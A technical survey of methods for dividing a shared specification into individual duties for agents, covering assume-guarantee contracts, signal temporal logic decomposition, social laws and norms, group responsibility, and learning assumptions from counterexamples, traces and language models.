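Suppose two machines share a power supply, and their consumption must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, with neither value negative. If machine 1 already guarantees x₁ ≤ 4, eliminating x₁ gives machine 2 the duty x₂ ≤ 6. Otherwise, any two limits b₁ and b₂ that add up to 10 are sufficient:

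x₁ ≤ b₁ and x₂ ≤ b₂, where b₁ + b₂ = 10

With equal limits of 5, the machines can no longer use 8 and 1, although the total of 9 is safe. The safe combinations form a triangle with an area of 50, while the combinations that respect both limits form a square with an area of 25, so the limits rule out half of the safe combinations by area. Other limits rule out even more, because the area they allow, b₁ × b₂, is largest when both are 5.

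Limits with a smaller area can be more useful. If machine 1 often needs 8 units and machine 2 rarely needs more than 2, limits of 8 and 2 are better, although their area is only 16. If machine 2 can see x₁ before it acts, machine 1 only has to stay within 10, and machine 2 can follow the rule x₂ ≤ 10 − x₁. Together, these rules allow every safe combination.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends these numerical limits to behavior over time. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, and its time operators have explicit intervals. For example, Kanno and colleagues use this requirement for two connected water tanks with levels h and h′, measured relative to their normal levels:

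□[0,300] (−8 ≤ h ≤ 8) ∧ ◇[0,200] □[0,100] (h′ ≥ −4)

The upper tank must stay within 8 units of its normal level for 300 seconds. At some point in the first 200 seconds, the lower tank must also begin a 100-second period in which it never falls more than 4 units below normal.

STL also measures how well a trace satisfies a requirement, using a margin called robustness that is positive if the requirement holds and negative if it fails. As Tumova and colleagues explain, the robustness of "always" is the smallest margin over its interval, and that of "eventually" is the largest. If the upper tank's level never goes above 6 or below −5, the first part of the formula has a robustness of 2. They also note that, unlike LTL synthesis, STL synthesis is undecidable in general because STL describes continuous signals. Many methods therefore use discrete time steps and a fixed time horizon.

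Damera and colleagues show that the quotient of two STL contracts is again an STL contract, because the formula for the quotient uses only "and", "or" and "not". The quotient can still contain hidden variables, so in their method an engineer rewrites the duty in terms of signals that the controller can observe, and software checks that the new version refines the quotient.

### Choosing limits by convex optimization

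*Signal Temporal Logic Task Decomposition via Convex Optimization* (2021) starts with a global STL formula and a team already divided into sub-teams. It replaces each shared inequality with a box for each sub-team, which limits how far every coordinate may be from a center. An optimization program chooses the centers and sizes of the boxes, making them as large as possible while ensuring that they satisfy the original inequality. The machines' limits of 5 and 5 are a one-dimensional version of this solution.

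The program is convex, so any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. Such programs are usually much easier to solve than mixed-integer programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

"Eventually" needs special treatment because the machines must meet their local targets at the same time. Suppose the two machines must satisfy ◇[0,60](x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10). If each only has to fall to 5 at some time in the minute, machine 1 might do so after 10 seconds and machine 2 after 50, and the sum might never fall to 10. The local duties could instead require both machines to be at or below 5 after exactly 60 seconds, but this excludes teams that would have succeeded only at an earlier time. The 2021 paper considers two versions of the local tasks, which differ in how they treat "eventually".

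*Communication-Constrained STL Task Decomposition through Convex Optimization* (Marchesini, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to agents that can communicate only with their neighbors. For example, three robots move along a line, and robots 1 and 3 can communicate with robot 2 but not with each other. If robots 1 and 3 must stay within 10 m of each other, it is enough for each to stay within 5 m of robot 2. This again rules out some safe behavior, since robots 1 and 3 could stay together while far from robot 2. A convex program chooses new limits that are as loose as possible.

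With several tasks, the new limits can contradict each other. For example, one task might require robot 2 to be at least 6 m ahead of robot 1 at a time when another allows at most 5 m. Marchesini and colleagues define such conflicts for the part of STL they use and exclude solutions that contain them. They demonstrate the method in simulations.

### Promises between coupled systems

In the examples so far, agents share a requirement but do not physically affect each other. *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) considers subsystems that do. Each subsystem has linear dynamics and treats the others' influence as a disturbance. Its contract assumes a limit on this disturbance and guarantees limits on the subsystem's state and control inputs.

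These promises are circular. Consider two machines whose controllers cancel their own deviations at every step. What remains is half of the other machine's previous deviation plus an outside disturbance of at most 1:

x₁(t + 1) = ½ x₂(t) + d₁(t)

x₂(t + 1) = ½ x₁(t) + d₂(t)

If machine 1 promises to keep its deviation within α₁ and machine 2 within α₂, they can keep these promises if

α₁ ≥ ½ α₂ + 1 and α₂ ≥ ½ α₁ + 1

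The smallest solution is α₁ = α₂ = 2. The circularity is harmless because each promise depends only on the other machine's previous step, so the induction over time steps applies. But if the factor were 1 instead of ½, each limit would have to exceed the other by 1, which is impossible for finite limits.

Ghasemi and colleagues apply the same principle in many dimensions. They describe each promised set as a zonotope, a symmetric shape built from line segments, such as a parallelogram, and let the lengths of the segments vary. The set of lengths for which all the contracts fit together is then convex.

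They also define a potential function, which measures how far the subsystems' behavior would exceed their promises. In the small example, promises of α₁ = α₂ = 1 give a potential of 1, because each machine may deviate by 1.5, which is 0.5 more than promised. The contracts fit together when the potential is zero. Each subsystem solves a small linear program to find its excess and how that excess would change with each promise. The algorithm adds up these results, adjusts all the promises slightly in the direction that best lowers the potential, and repeats. If the lowest potential is above zero, the method has not found a correct set of contracts and must be repeated with more detailed shapes.

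The resulting controllers need only their own subsystem's state and do not communicate. The method covers staying within limits forever, and reaching or avoiding certain states within a fixed time. Ghasemi and colleagues tested the first task on randomly placed subsystems with two dimensions each:

| Total dimensions | Coupling parameter | One program, central controller | One program, local controllers | Small programs, local controllers |
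|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.1 | 1,047 s | 192 s | 0.64 s |
| 100 | 0.1 | timeout | 961 s | 3.6 s |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | timeout | timeout | 27 s |
| 20,000 | 0.00001 | timeout | timeout | 217 s |

The last row covers 10,000 subsystems, but they hardly affect each other. The researchers reduced the coupling as the network grew, because otherwise there might have been no solution. The times also exclude setting up the programs.

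### Contracts that allow regrouping

Treating every neighbor as a disturbance makes each agent cautious. If some agents plan together instead, they know more about each other's behavior but must solve a larger problem. Kanno and colleagues' method lets a designer change which agents plan together without rechecking the contracts.

The correctness condition from the first section rules out cyclic dependencies between groups, but regrouping agents can create them. For example, in a ring of 12 agents, agent 1 might make an assumption about agent 12, and agent 3 might make one about agent 2. These two dependencies don't form a cycle, but if agents 1 and 2 form one group and the other ten form another, each group depends on the other.

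Kanno and colleagues prove that no grouping can create such a cycle if only one agent makes restrictive assumptions, or if all restrictive assumptions are about the same agent. An assumption is restrictive if it excludes something the neighbor could do. For agents in a one-way ring, this condition is also necessary.

In their test, each of 12 agents controls a pump that also sends water into the next agent's upper tank. Agent 12 can vary its pump voltage by up to 1.5 units, but agent 1 assumes that it stays within 1 unit. This is the only restrictive assumption. Each group plans 75 steps ahead with a mixed-integer program, which needs yes-or-no variables to record which parts of the STL formulas hold at which times. The table gives the lowest robustness of any group and the longest computing time:

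| Grouping | Lowest robustness | Longest time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 single agents | −2.18 | 0.34 s | most groups fail |
| 3 groups of four | −1.76 | 5.28 s | one group fails |
| 2 groups of six | 1.24 | 27.28 s | all succeed |
| All 12 together | 2.83 | 161.89 s | all succeed |
| Groups of four, two, three and three | 0.82 | 5.44 s | all succeed |

The last grouping works because the designers placed the borders so that only agents with loose requirements receive water from outside their group. The single assumption also helps, because agent 1 needs it to succeed when planning alone.

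The theorem holds for any dynamics, but the controllers require linear dynamics and linear inequalities. The agents may also affect each other only through their control inputs. The method doesn't choose the machines' limits of 5 and 5 or which robot gives way at the crossing, because the global specification already consists of one formula per agent. Earlier methods that do choose contracts and controllers together use one large mixed-integer program for all the groups, which a designer must solve again after every regrouping.

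### When the team cannot meet every requirement

Sometimes the environment makes it impossible to satisfy every requirement completely. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2025) uses a version of LTL that gives each trace a score between 0 and 1. The team must achieve the best possible score for each sequence of inputs.

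In one example, two vehicles deliver goods to a construction site and a third films it. After each call, the filming vehicle and at least one delivery vehicle must arrive within two steps. This shared task counts for half of the score, and each vehicle's own requirements count for a sixth. The delivery vehicles should avoid bad weather and must repeatedly spend two consecutive steps at their base.

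If there is a call and bad weather at every step, the best possible score is 5/6. There are three ways to reach it:

| Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Shared task | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 | both delivery vehicles travel in bad weather |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | vehicle 1 does not rest enough at its base |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | vehicle 2 does not rest enough at its base |

A contract in this framework lists which of these combinations are allowed for each input. It also includes assumptions and guarantees that coordinate the agents, for example by making the two delivery vehicles take turns. Otherwise, agents can choose how to reach their scores.

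Dewes and Dimitrova prove that a team that satisfies such a contract also satisfies the global specification, and every successful team satisfies some such contract, though in the worst case that contract fixes each agent's complete program. They assume that the shared requirement is a safety property and that every agent sees all the inputs and the other agents' outputs. Their algorithm checks a contract that a designer supplies but does not compute one.

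The tests covered six systems with three to six agents. Checking the contract took between 1.5 and 439 seconds. Checking the whole team directly was faster for three of the systems, but it exceeded the 30-minute limit for two others. After a change to one agent, rechecking only that agent took at most 24 seconds.

An old contract can become unsuitable even when the requirements are relaxed. If vehicle 1 no longer loses points for traveling in bad weather, for example, a contract that still sends vehicle 2 out in the storm remains easy to satisfy, but it no longer gives the team the best possible score.

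## Norms and collective obligations

Contracts that suit one set of goals may not suit the next, and nobody can recompute them for every errand in a warehouse where many people program the robots and keep sending them to new places. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, propose fixing in advance a social law that forbids some actions in some states and leaves each programmer free to plan within it. Their simplest example is keeping to the right. If every robot does this, the robots avoid head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

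### Useful laws

Formally, a social law is a set of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids action a in every state where φ is true. A law against all movement would prevent every collision, but no robot could do its job. The designer therefore chooses a set F of focal states, between which agents may need to travel. A law is useful if it meets this condition:

for all s₁ and s₂ in F, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to reach s₂

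The plan must work whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey the law too.

For robots without sensors, Shoham and Tennenholtz give a law that sends every robot around one closed loop, one cell per step. On a grid with four rows and four columns, it prescribes these moves:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | ↓ | ← | ← | ← |
| Row 3 | → | → | ↓ | ↑ |
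| Row 2 | ↓ | ← | ← | ↑ |
| Row 1 | → | → | → | ↑ |

Robots in different cells always move to different cells, so they never collide. Every robot reaches every cell within 15 steps, so the law is useful. But a robot at the left end of row 3 needs all 15 steps to reach the cell directly above it.

If robots can detect others one cell away, a better law is available. It lays a coarse grid of one-way streets over the cells, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, and prescribes a route inside each block. With few robots on a large n × n grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps takes at most about t + 2n.

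Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so no polynomial algorithm exists unless P = NP. They reduce from the NP-complete problem of finding truth values that satisfy a formula such as (x ∨ y ∨ ¬z) ∧ (¬x ∨ y ∨ z). Each clause becomes a state and each literal an action. Action x takes the agent to the next clause only if the law forbids ¬x, and action ¬x does so only if the law forbids x. A law that lets the agent reach the end must permit an action that advances it from every clause. Actions x and ¬x cannot both advance the agent, because the law would have to both permit and forbid x. The advancing actions therefore give consistent truth values that satisfy the formula.

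A slow computation may be acceptable because a designer needs to find the law only once. The problem also becomes solvable in polynomial time if an agent's state consists of a few separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few rules affect each part.

### Laws with fewer restrictions

The closed loop leaves the robots no choices at all. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, call a useful law minimal if no other useful law permits everything it permits and more. In their example, robots move between stations on a circular track and can see two stations in each direction. The law "always move clockwise" is useful but not minimal. Two weaker rules are enough:

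- A robot may not stay where it is if the station directly behind it is occupied.
- A robot may move backward only if the two stations behind it are free.

If another robot is directly behind, the robot in front must move on. If the other robot is two stations behind, the robot in front may stay but must not back up, so the two cannot meet at the station between them. Moving clockwise is always legal, so every robot can still reach every station.

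Deciding whether a useful law would stay useful without one of its bans is NP-hard, because the other agents may need new plans to cope with the added behavior. A minimal law can also require more of the agents. The two rules above require working sensors, while "always move clockwise" requires none. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz therefore also study simple laws, which require agents to distinguish fewer situations.

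Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, look for the smallest set of bans when each agent acts only once. In their example, factories a, b and c must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Writing a₁ for "factory a dumps on day 1", the outcomes to prevent are

{a₁, b₁, c₁}, {a₂, b₂, c₂} and {a₃, b₃, c₃}

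Shi and Naumov call a law useful if it bans at least one action from each set. Banning a₁, b₂ and c₃ is enough, and no law with only two bans is useful.

This is the vertex cover problem for hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two points. Finding the smallest law is NP-hard, but polynomial-time algorithms can find one with at most k times as many bans as necessary, where k is the number of agents. The simplest such algorithm picks a set that contains no banned action, bans everything in it, and repeats. Here it bans all nine actions, three times the minimum. The designer can then lift unnecessary bans one at a time, which is easy here because each check only compares the law with a list of outcomes.

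Shi and Naumov also show that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor smaller than k by any fixed amount unless P = NP. The conjecture concerns how hard certain problems are to approximate.

This definition of "useful" is weaker than the original because it ignores the agents' own goals. For example, banning a₁, a₂ and a₃ also protects the fish with three bans, but factory a can never dump.

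### One law for everyone, or a duty for each role

Shi and Naumov's bans apply to every agent that has the banned action, which can make a good law impossible. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails and must not make the same choice. With such bans, the only useful law forbids both choices to both agents. If bans can differ between agents, the designer can forbid heads to one and tails to the other.

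The crossing poses the same problem, since the robots get stuck if both must wait and crash if both must go. A uniform law can still work if it refers to something that distinguishes the agents. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's street grid, robots that reach a junction at the same time give priority to the one moving along a column, so only one has to wait even though all follow the same rule.

Where the situation provides no such difference, the law can assign roles. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz consider processes that must agree on a bit by a deadline, after at least one of them has sent a message. Any process may send the first message, but if none has done so by the second-to-last round, the process designated "general" must. Without this role, each process could wait for another to begin. However, somebody has to assign the role, and reassign it if the general leaves. A uniform law allows robots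 to join or leave without this step.

### Norms that change over time

All these laws depend only on the current state, which is sometimes not enough. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a producer can serve only one customer at a time and two customers keep making requests. When both are waiting, a fixed law can forbid serving customer 1, forbid serving customer 2, or forbid neither. Either prohibition means that one customer never receives anything, but without a prohibition the producer may still neglect one customer forever.

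Huang and colleagues solve this by giving the norm a memory, called its normative state. For two robots that take turns at the crossing, this state records whose turn it is and changes after each delivery.

The designer states the goal in computation tree logic (CTL), which can refer to different possible futures. AG(request → AF served) means that every request is eventually met in every possible future, while AG(request → EF served) means only that each request is met in at least one possible future. For CTL goals, deciding whether a suitable norm exists is NP-complete if norms have no memory and EXPTIME-complete if they do. The problem with memory therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, even if P = NP, and the norm may need exponentially many states.

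These norms forbid joint actions, such as robots 1 and 2 both moving. The synthesis may therefore return a restriction on the whole team that still has to be divided into individual duties.

A newcomer also has to learn which norm is in force. If customers always request the same product, taking turns and serving a queue can produce the same sequence of deliveries, so a newcomer can't distinguish them just by watching, but it can if it is able to cancel and repeat its requests. Huang and colleagues show that an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a newcomer will recognize the norm whatever it does. Checking whether it could recognize the norm by choosing its actions well is PSPACE-complete, which means the known algorithms may take exponential time.

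### Norms from recorded behavior

The methods above need a model of what the agents can do. If other companies build the agents, the designer may have only records of their behavior. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2021) starts from finite traces labeled good or bad, depending on whether the system achieved its objective. The traces may show, for example, that collisions follow speeding. A norm against speeding is better than "do not collide", because an agent can avoid speeding but no single agent controls whether a collision happens.

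The algorithm looks for a conditional norm, which has a condition C, a state Z that is either prohibited or required, and a deadline D:

- A trace violates the prohibition (C, P(Z), D) if C holds at some step i, Z holds at the same or a later step j, and D holds at no step between them.
- A trace violates the obligation (C, O(Z), D) if C holds at some step i, D holds at the same or a later step j, and Z holds at no step from i to j.

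Suppose the records contain one trace of each kind:

| Label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | enter loading area | drive fast | leave loading area | – |
| Good | enter loading area | drive slowly | leave loading area | drive fast |

The bad trace violates the norm (enter, P(fast), leave), but the good trace complies with it because the robot leaves before it speeds up. A general ban on driving fast would wrongly rule out the good trace.

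Deciding whether there is a norm that every bad trace violates and no good trace violates is NP-complete, for both prohibitions and obligations. For prohibitions, the choice of deadline alone makes the problem hard, since a deadline that keeps a good trace from violating the norm may do the same for a bad one. Deciding whether a small enough change to an existing norm would separate the traces is also NP-complete. This problem matters when people already know and accept the old norm.

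Sometimes no conditional norm can separate the good traces from the bad ones, for example when s₁ s₂ s₃ is good and s₁ s₁ s₂ s₃ is bad, because conditional norms cannot express how long a state lasts. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can, and there are methods that learn LTL formulas from traces.

A norm that fits the records may also fail to prevent future collisions, because they may have causes absent from the records and agents may change their behavior once the norm applies.

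### What members owe when the group has a duty

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, also deals with the obligations of groups. If two people ought to carry a heavy table upstairs, it does not follow that each ought to carry it, since neither can do so alone. The group's obligation also does not settle who should take which end.

According to Royakkers, Grossi and Dignum, in *Organizational Structure and Responsibility*, the answer depends on the group's plan and on the role of each member:

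1. The plan divides the group's task τ into subtasks τ₁, …, τₙ, to be done in sequence or at the same time. Completing them all must achieve τ.
2. The plan assigns each subtask τⱼ to a role rⱼ.
3. An agent that fills role rⱼ ought to achieve τⱼ.

At a journal, for example, the editor might distribute the papers, the reviewers then assess them in parallel, and the editor decides.

The first step requires the duties to be sufficient, but none of the three steps ensures that an agent can carry out its duty. The organization has to help with this through three kinds of links between roles. A power link lets one agent create obligations for another by delegating a task. A coordination link can oblige an agent to pass on information that another needs for its task. A control link makes one agent responsible for checking another's work and responding to failures.

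The duty to pass on information resembles the one that Finkbeiner and colleagues compute from a specification, but here it follows from the organization's structure. A person has to supply both that structure and the plan, so the logic derives individual duties from a plan but does not find a plan for a given goal.

### Who is at fault when the group fails

If the agents' obligations are sufficient, a failure of the global specification means that at least one agent violated its obligation. That agent may not deserve the blame. Royakkers and colleagues distinguish several cases:

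- An agent is causally responsible if something it did or failed to do made the task impossible, or less likely to succeed.
- It is also blameworthy if it knew that this would happen.
- It is socially responsible if the plan assigned the failed task to its role, whoever caused the failure.

If the editor forgets to tell a reviewer about a paper and the review never arrives, the reviewer caused the failure but is not blameworthy. If the reviewer instead delegates the paper to an assistant who neglects it, the assistant caused the failure. The reviewer remains socially responsible, however, because delegation gives the assistant a duty without removing the reviewer's own.

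Shi and Naumov require a law to make at least one agent responsible for each prohibited outcome, and they call such a law gap-free. An agent is responsible if it broke the law. If nobody broke the law, an agent is responsible if it had a safe action, meaning a legal action that would have prevented the outcome as long as the others obeyed.

For the three factories, the single ban on a₁ is enough. If all three dump on day 1, factory a breaks the law. If they all dump on day 2 or 3, b and c are responsible, since either could have dumped safely on day 1. With no ban, no factory has a safe day, and nobody is responsible.

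A gap-free law leaves the factories more freedom to negotiate than the three bans of a useful law. But the fish can still die even if every factory obeys it. Finding the smallest gap-free law is also NP-hard.

### Rules that agents can break

Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that every agent obeys the law it is given. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when different designers build the agents, some agents may find it irrational to follow a given law. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz note that even a willing agent may break the law if a faulty sensor misreports the agent's state.

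A designer who controls the agents' programs can build the rules in, so forbidden actions never occur. Huang and colleagues treat norms this way. The guarantee is then as strong as the law, but the agents cannot make exceptions, so a robot could not enter the crossing out of turn even to escape a falling shelf.

In an open system, the designer usually has to rely on sanctions. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that an agent incurs a penalty, such as a fine, when it violates a norm. Huang and colleagues suggest replacing each ban with a cost for every agent, but leave this for future work. Agents can then break a rule when obeying it would be worse, so the global specification holds only while they find obedience worthwhile. Someone also has to detect violations and set the penalties high enough. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz expect minimal laws to be easier to enforce because they restrict agents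 less.

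## Learning duties from counterexamples, traces and language models

Dell'Anna and colleagues look for a norm that fits a fixed set of labeled traces. If the agents' programs are available, a learning algorithm can also test each guess against the programs and use the errors to improve the next one. Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu developed such a method for checking finished systems in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003).

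Given two components M₁ and M₂ and a safety property P for the pair, the method looks for an assumption A that makes two premises true:

1. M₁ satisfies P in any environment that satisfies A.
2. M₂ satisfies A.

Together the premises imply that the pair satisfies P, so A is a sufficient duty for M₂. Since M₂ already exists, checking premise 2 also shows whether it can meet this duty. The method can save memory because neither premise involves both components. A model checker that examines M₁ and M₂ together may have to store every combination of their states, whereas A may be much smaller than M₂.

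### Queries and conjectures

Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, define the weakest assumption A_w for M₁ by a condition on every possible environment E:

M₁ and E together satisfy P if and only if E satisfies A_w

The contract quotient has the same property. For finite-state components, a finite automaton can represent A_w, and the L* algorithm can learn this automaton. Angluin published L* in 1987, and Rivest and Schapire later improved it. The algorithm sends two kinds of question to a program called the teacher, which here relies on a model checker:

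- A membership query contains a sequence of M₂'s actions. The teacher simulates the sequence on M₁ and rejects it if M₁ could then violate P.
- A conjecture contains a complete automaton as a candidate for A. The teacher tests premise 1 and, if it holds, premise 2.

A conjecture can have four outcomes:

| Premise 1 | Premise 2 | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| fails | not tested | A allows a harmful sequence, so L* strengthens A |
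| holds | holds | the system satisfies P |
| holds | fails on a sequence that is harmless for M₁ | A is too strict, so L* weakens A |
| holds | fails on a sequence that makes M₁ violate P | the system violates P |

The search always ends. If A_w has n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong conjectures before it reaches A_w, which satisfies premise 1 by definition. If M₂ then fails premise 2, it produces a sequence that makes M₁ violate P. The search often ends earlier, because A only has to work for this M₂.

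### A run by hand

Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate the method with a communication channel. It has two components: Input, which repeats the actions *input*, *send* and *ack*, and Output, which repeats *send*, *output* and *ack*. The two components perform *send* and *ack* together. P requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. Input is M₁, so A describes how Output may use its three actions.

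1. L* begins with the empty sequence and the three single actions. Only *output* is harmful, because it could come before any input.
2. The first conjecture forbids *output* and allows everything else. Premise 1 fails because Input can perform *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*, which puts two inputs in a row.
3. The counterexample shows that a sequence can be harmless by itself but harmful if *ack* follows. L* therefore also asks about each sequence followed by *ack*. The table shows the answers, except for longer sequences that begin with *output*, which are all harmful:

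| Sequence | By itself | Followed by *ack* | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | harmless | harmless | 0 |
| *ack* | harmless | harmless | 0 |
| *send* | harmless | harmful | 1 |
| *output* | harmful | harmful | error |
| *send*, *output* | harmless | harmless | 0 |
| *send*, *ack* | harmful | harmful | error |
| *send*, *send* | harmless | harmless | 0 |

4. L* assigns sequences with the same two answers to the same state. In the resulting automaton, *output* is forbidden in state 0 and *ack* is forbidden in state 1.
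5. The model checker confirms both premises, and the search ends.

Output's duty is therefore to wait for data before producing an output, and to produce the output before acknowledging the data.

The row for *send*, *send* marks two consecutive sends as harmless only because Input never sends again before an acknowledgment. The automaton treats them like the empty sequence and so forbids an output after them, which is stricter than necessary. If an engineer replaces Output with a version that accepts several sends before each output, premise 2 fails on *send*, *send*, *output*. The teacher finds this sequence harmless for Input, so L* weakens the assumption. L* reaches A_w two conjectures later, and both premises hold.

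L* can also learn a duty for a component that does not exist yet. Cobleigh and colleagues suggest replacing the test of premise 2 with a set of test sequences designed to expose any error in the conjecture. For larger teams, they suggest treating all components except M₁ as a single M₂ and applying the method again to premise 2. The assumption learned for M₁ then becomes the property that the remaining components must satisfy.

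### Does learning save work?

Cobleigh and colleagues tested the method on software for K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. Two components shared a variable, and P restricted when one of them could read it. After four conjectures, the method found that the system violated P. It explored at most 464 states at once, while a direct check of both components explored 3,630. But it took 8.6 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the direct check.

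*Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), a much broader study, reached a less favorable result. It examined every way of dividing each system in a set into two parts, using two verification tools, and then enlarged the systems by adding copies of their repeated parts. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than a direct check in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. The study calls these results discouraging. Because it tried every division, they cannot be due to an unlucky choice of where to split the system.

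A learned assumption can be useful even when finding it takes longer than checking the system directly. In *Assume, Guarantee or Repair*, Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues (2022) point out that if an engineer later replaces component M₂, it is enough to check that the new component satisfies the assumption A. They also mention that letting assumptions refer to fewer actions can make them smaller.

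### Repairing a component

The original method stops when it finds a real violation, but Frenkel and colleagues' method repairs M₂ and continues. In their example, M₂ reads a password, asks again until the password has at least four digits, and sends it to M₁. M₁ "encrypts" the password by doubling it and sends back the result. P requires the encrypted value to differ from the original and stay within the computer's number range.

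While searching for an assumption, the tool finds that a password of 2⁶³ becomes 2⁶⁴, which is too large. It then computes the condition password < 2⁶³, which rules out this behavior, and inserts it into M₂. In the next round, both premises hold, and M₂ has a new duty along with code that fulfills it. A different encryption in M₁ might also have solved the problem, but the method always repairs M₂, so whoever labels the components decides which one has to change.

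In most tests, the tool found a repair within two to five rounds, and the learned assumptions were much smaller than M₂. The programs can have infinitely many states, so a finite automaton may not be able to represent A_w. The method always ends if the original program is correct, but otherwise it may keep making repairs forever.

### Splitting an invariant

In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) divide proofs that use inductive invariants. An inductive invariant is a formula that is true at the start, stays true after every possible step, and implies the safety property. An invariant for a whole system becomes large and complicated because every component's steps must preserve it.

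Dardik and Kang give each component a contract and look for a local invariant that shows the component fulfills the contract. Only the component's own steps need to preserve the local invariant. The conjunction of all the local invariants is then an inductive invariant for the whole system.

Their running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol for updating several databases consistently. Each database reports when it is prepared, and a manager then tells the databases to commit or abort. A database that has not yet reported may also abort without being told. One database must never commit while another aborts. Two promises by the manager are enough to ensure this:

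- It sends a commit message only after every database has reported that it is prepared.
- It never sends both commit and abort messages.

If any database commits, the first promise implies that all of them had reported, so none can abort without a message, and the second promise implies that none receives an abort message. The manager can keep both promises by remembering which databases have reported and what it has decided. The proof works for any number of databases.

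Dardik and Kang applied the method to the standard two-phase commit protocol and to an industrial protocol used at MongoDB, a database company. No fully automatic method could find an invariant for the MongoDB protocol, but theirs did with some human help. They found evidence, from only two case studies, that local searches can be more efficient than a search for one global invariant.

### Learning GR(1) specifications from traces

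If the agents' programs are not available, the learning algorithm has no teacher and must learn from recorded behavior. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* presents GR1Mine, a tool that learns a complete GR(1) formula, with both assumptions and guarantees. It takes good and bad traces and a list of which variables belong to the environment and which to the system. Each trace is a lasso, a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever.

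GR1Mine treats the GR(1) form as a template with blanks for the initial conditions, the rules and the recurring conditions. It fills in the blanks as follows:

1. It chooses how many recurring conditions to include on each side, and whether to include initial conditions and rules. Each blank may contain up to a certain number of variables, with or without negation, joined by "and" or "or".
2. It writes the choice of variables and connectives as a formula for a SAT solver. Further SAT variables record whether each blank is true at each step of each trace.
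3. The places of the temporal operators are fixed, so the solver does not have to search for them. An initial condition must be true at the first step, a rule at every step, and a recurring condition at some step of the loop.
4. Every good trace that satisfies all the assumptions must also satisfy all the guarantees. Every bad trace must satisfy all the assumptions and violate at least one guarantee.
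5. If no solution exists, GR1Mine tries other combinations of conditions and then allows more variables in each blank. The solver keeps what it has learned from the failed attempts.

The researchers generated 20 good and 20 bad traces, each six steps long, from each of 120 existing specifications. They compared GR1Mine with ATLAS, a more general tool that learns LTL formulas, with a limit of three minutes per problem. The table shows how many problems each tool solved:

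| Original specifications | GR1Mine | ATLAS, any LTL formula | ATLAS, restricted GR(1) form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in GR(1) form | 60 | 33, of which 3 unrealizable | 22 |
| 60 not in GR(1) form | 38 | 18, of which 9 unrealizable | 1 |

All 98 of GR1Mine's formulas were realizable. ATLAS does not separate the environment from the system when it searches all LTL formulas, so it can produce duties that no system could fulfill. For example, it produced ◇request, although the environment controls the request. GR1Mine can use such a variable in a recurring condition only if that condition is an assumption.

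### Formulas that fit but are not sufficient

These tests measured whether a formula separated the traces and whether a system could realize it. A formula can pass both tests and still allow behavior that the original specification forbids. Suppose both robots are at the crossing at every step, and the records contain two traces:

| Label | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
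| Good | robot 1 moves | robot 2 moves | robot 1 moves | robot 2 moves | … |
| Bad | both move | both move | both move | both move | … |

The right safety rule is □(¬go₁ ∨ ¬go₂), but a simpler formula also separates the traces:

□◇at₁ → □◇¬go₁

This formula requires robot 1 to stand still infinitely often if it is at the crossing infinitely often. GR1Mine tries formulas with one variable per blank first, so it would stop at a formula like this one. Robot 1 can satisfy the formula by moving at every second step, but if robot 2 moves at every step, the robots crash repeatedly.

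More traces would rule out this formula, but no finite number of them can show that a learned duty is sufficient. That requires a check against the global specification, as in the first test for a set of duties. If the check fails, its counterexample can serve as another bad trace. L* includes a similar check in its loop and accepts an assumption only after the model checker has confirmed both premises. With such a check, the guesses can come from an unreliable source.

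### Language models as proposers

*Natural Synthesis* uses a language model to write circuits and a model checker to test each one. The language model receives a specification in a format based on LTL and writes the circuit in Verilog, a hardware description language. If the circuit fails the check, the language model also receives a trace that violates the specification. It can also label the specification unrealizable, but it must then write a circuit for the environment that makes every possible system violate the specification.

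On the 1,586 competition problems, GPT-5.5 finished 170 ahead of the best dedicated tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did better than the dedicated tools after repairs:

| Rounds of repair | Problems solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,193 |
| 1 | 1,311 |
| 2 | 1,355 |

The models' results depended heavily on step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.5 solved only 123 problems without it. The comparison does not show which approach uses less computation, because the dedicated tools had fixed time and memory limits, while the models ran at their highest reasoning settings.

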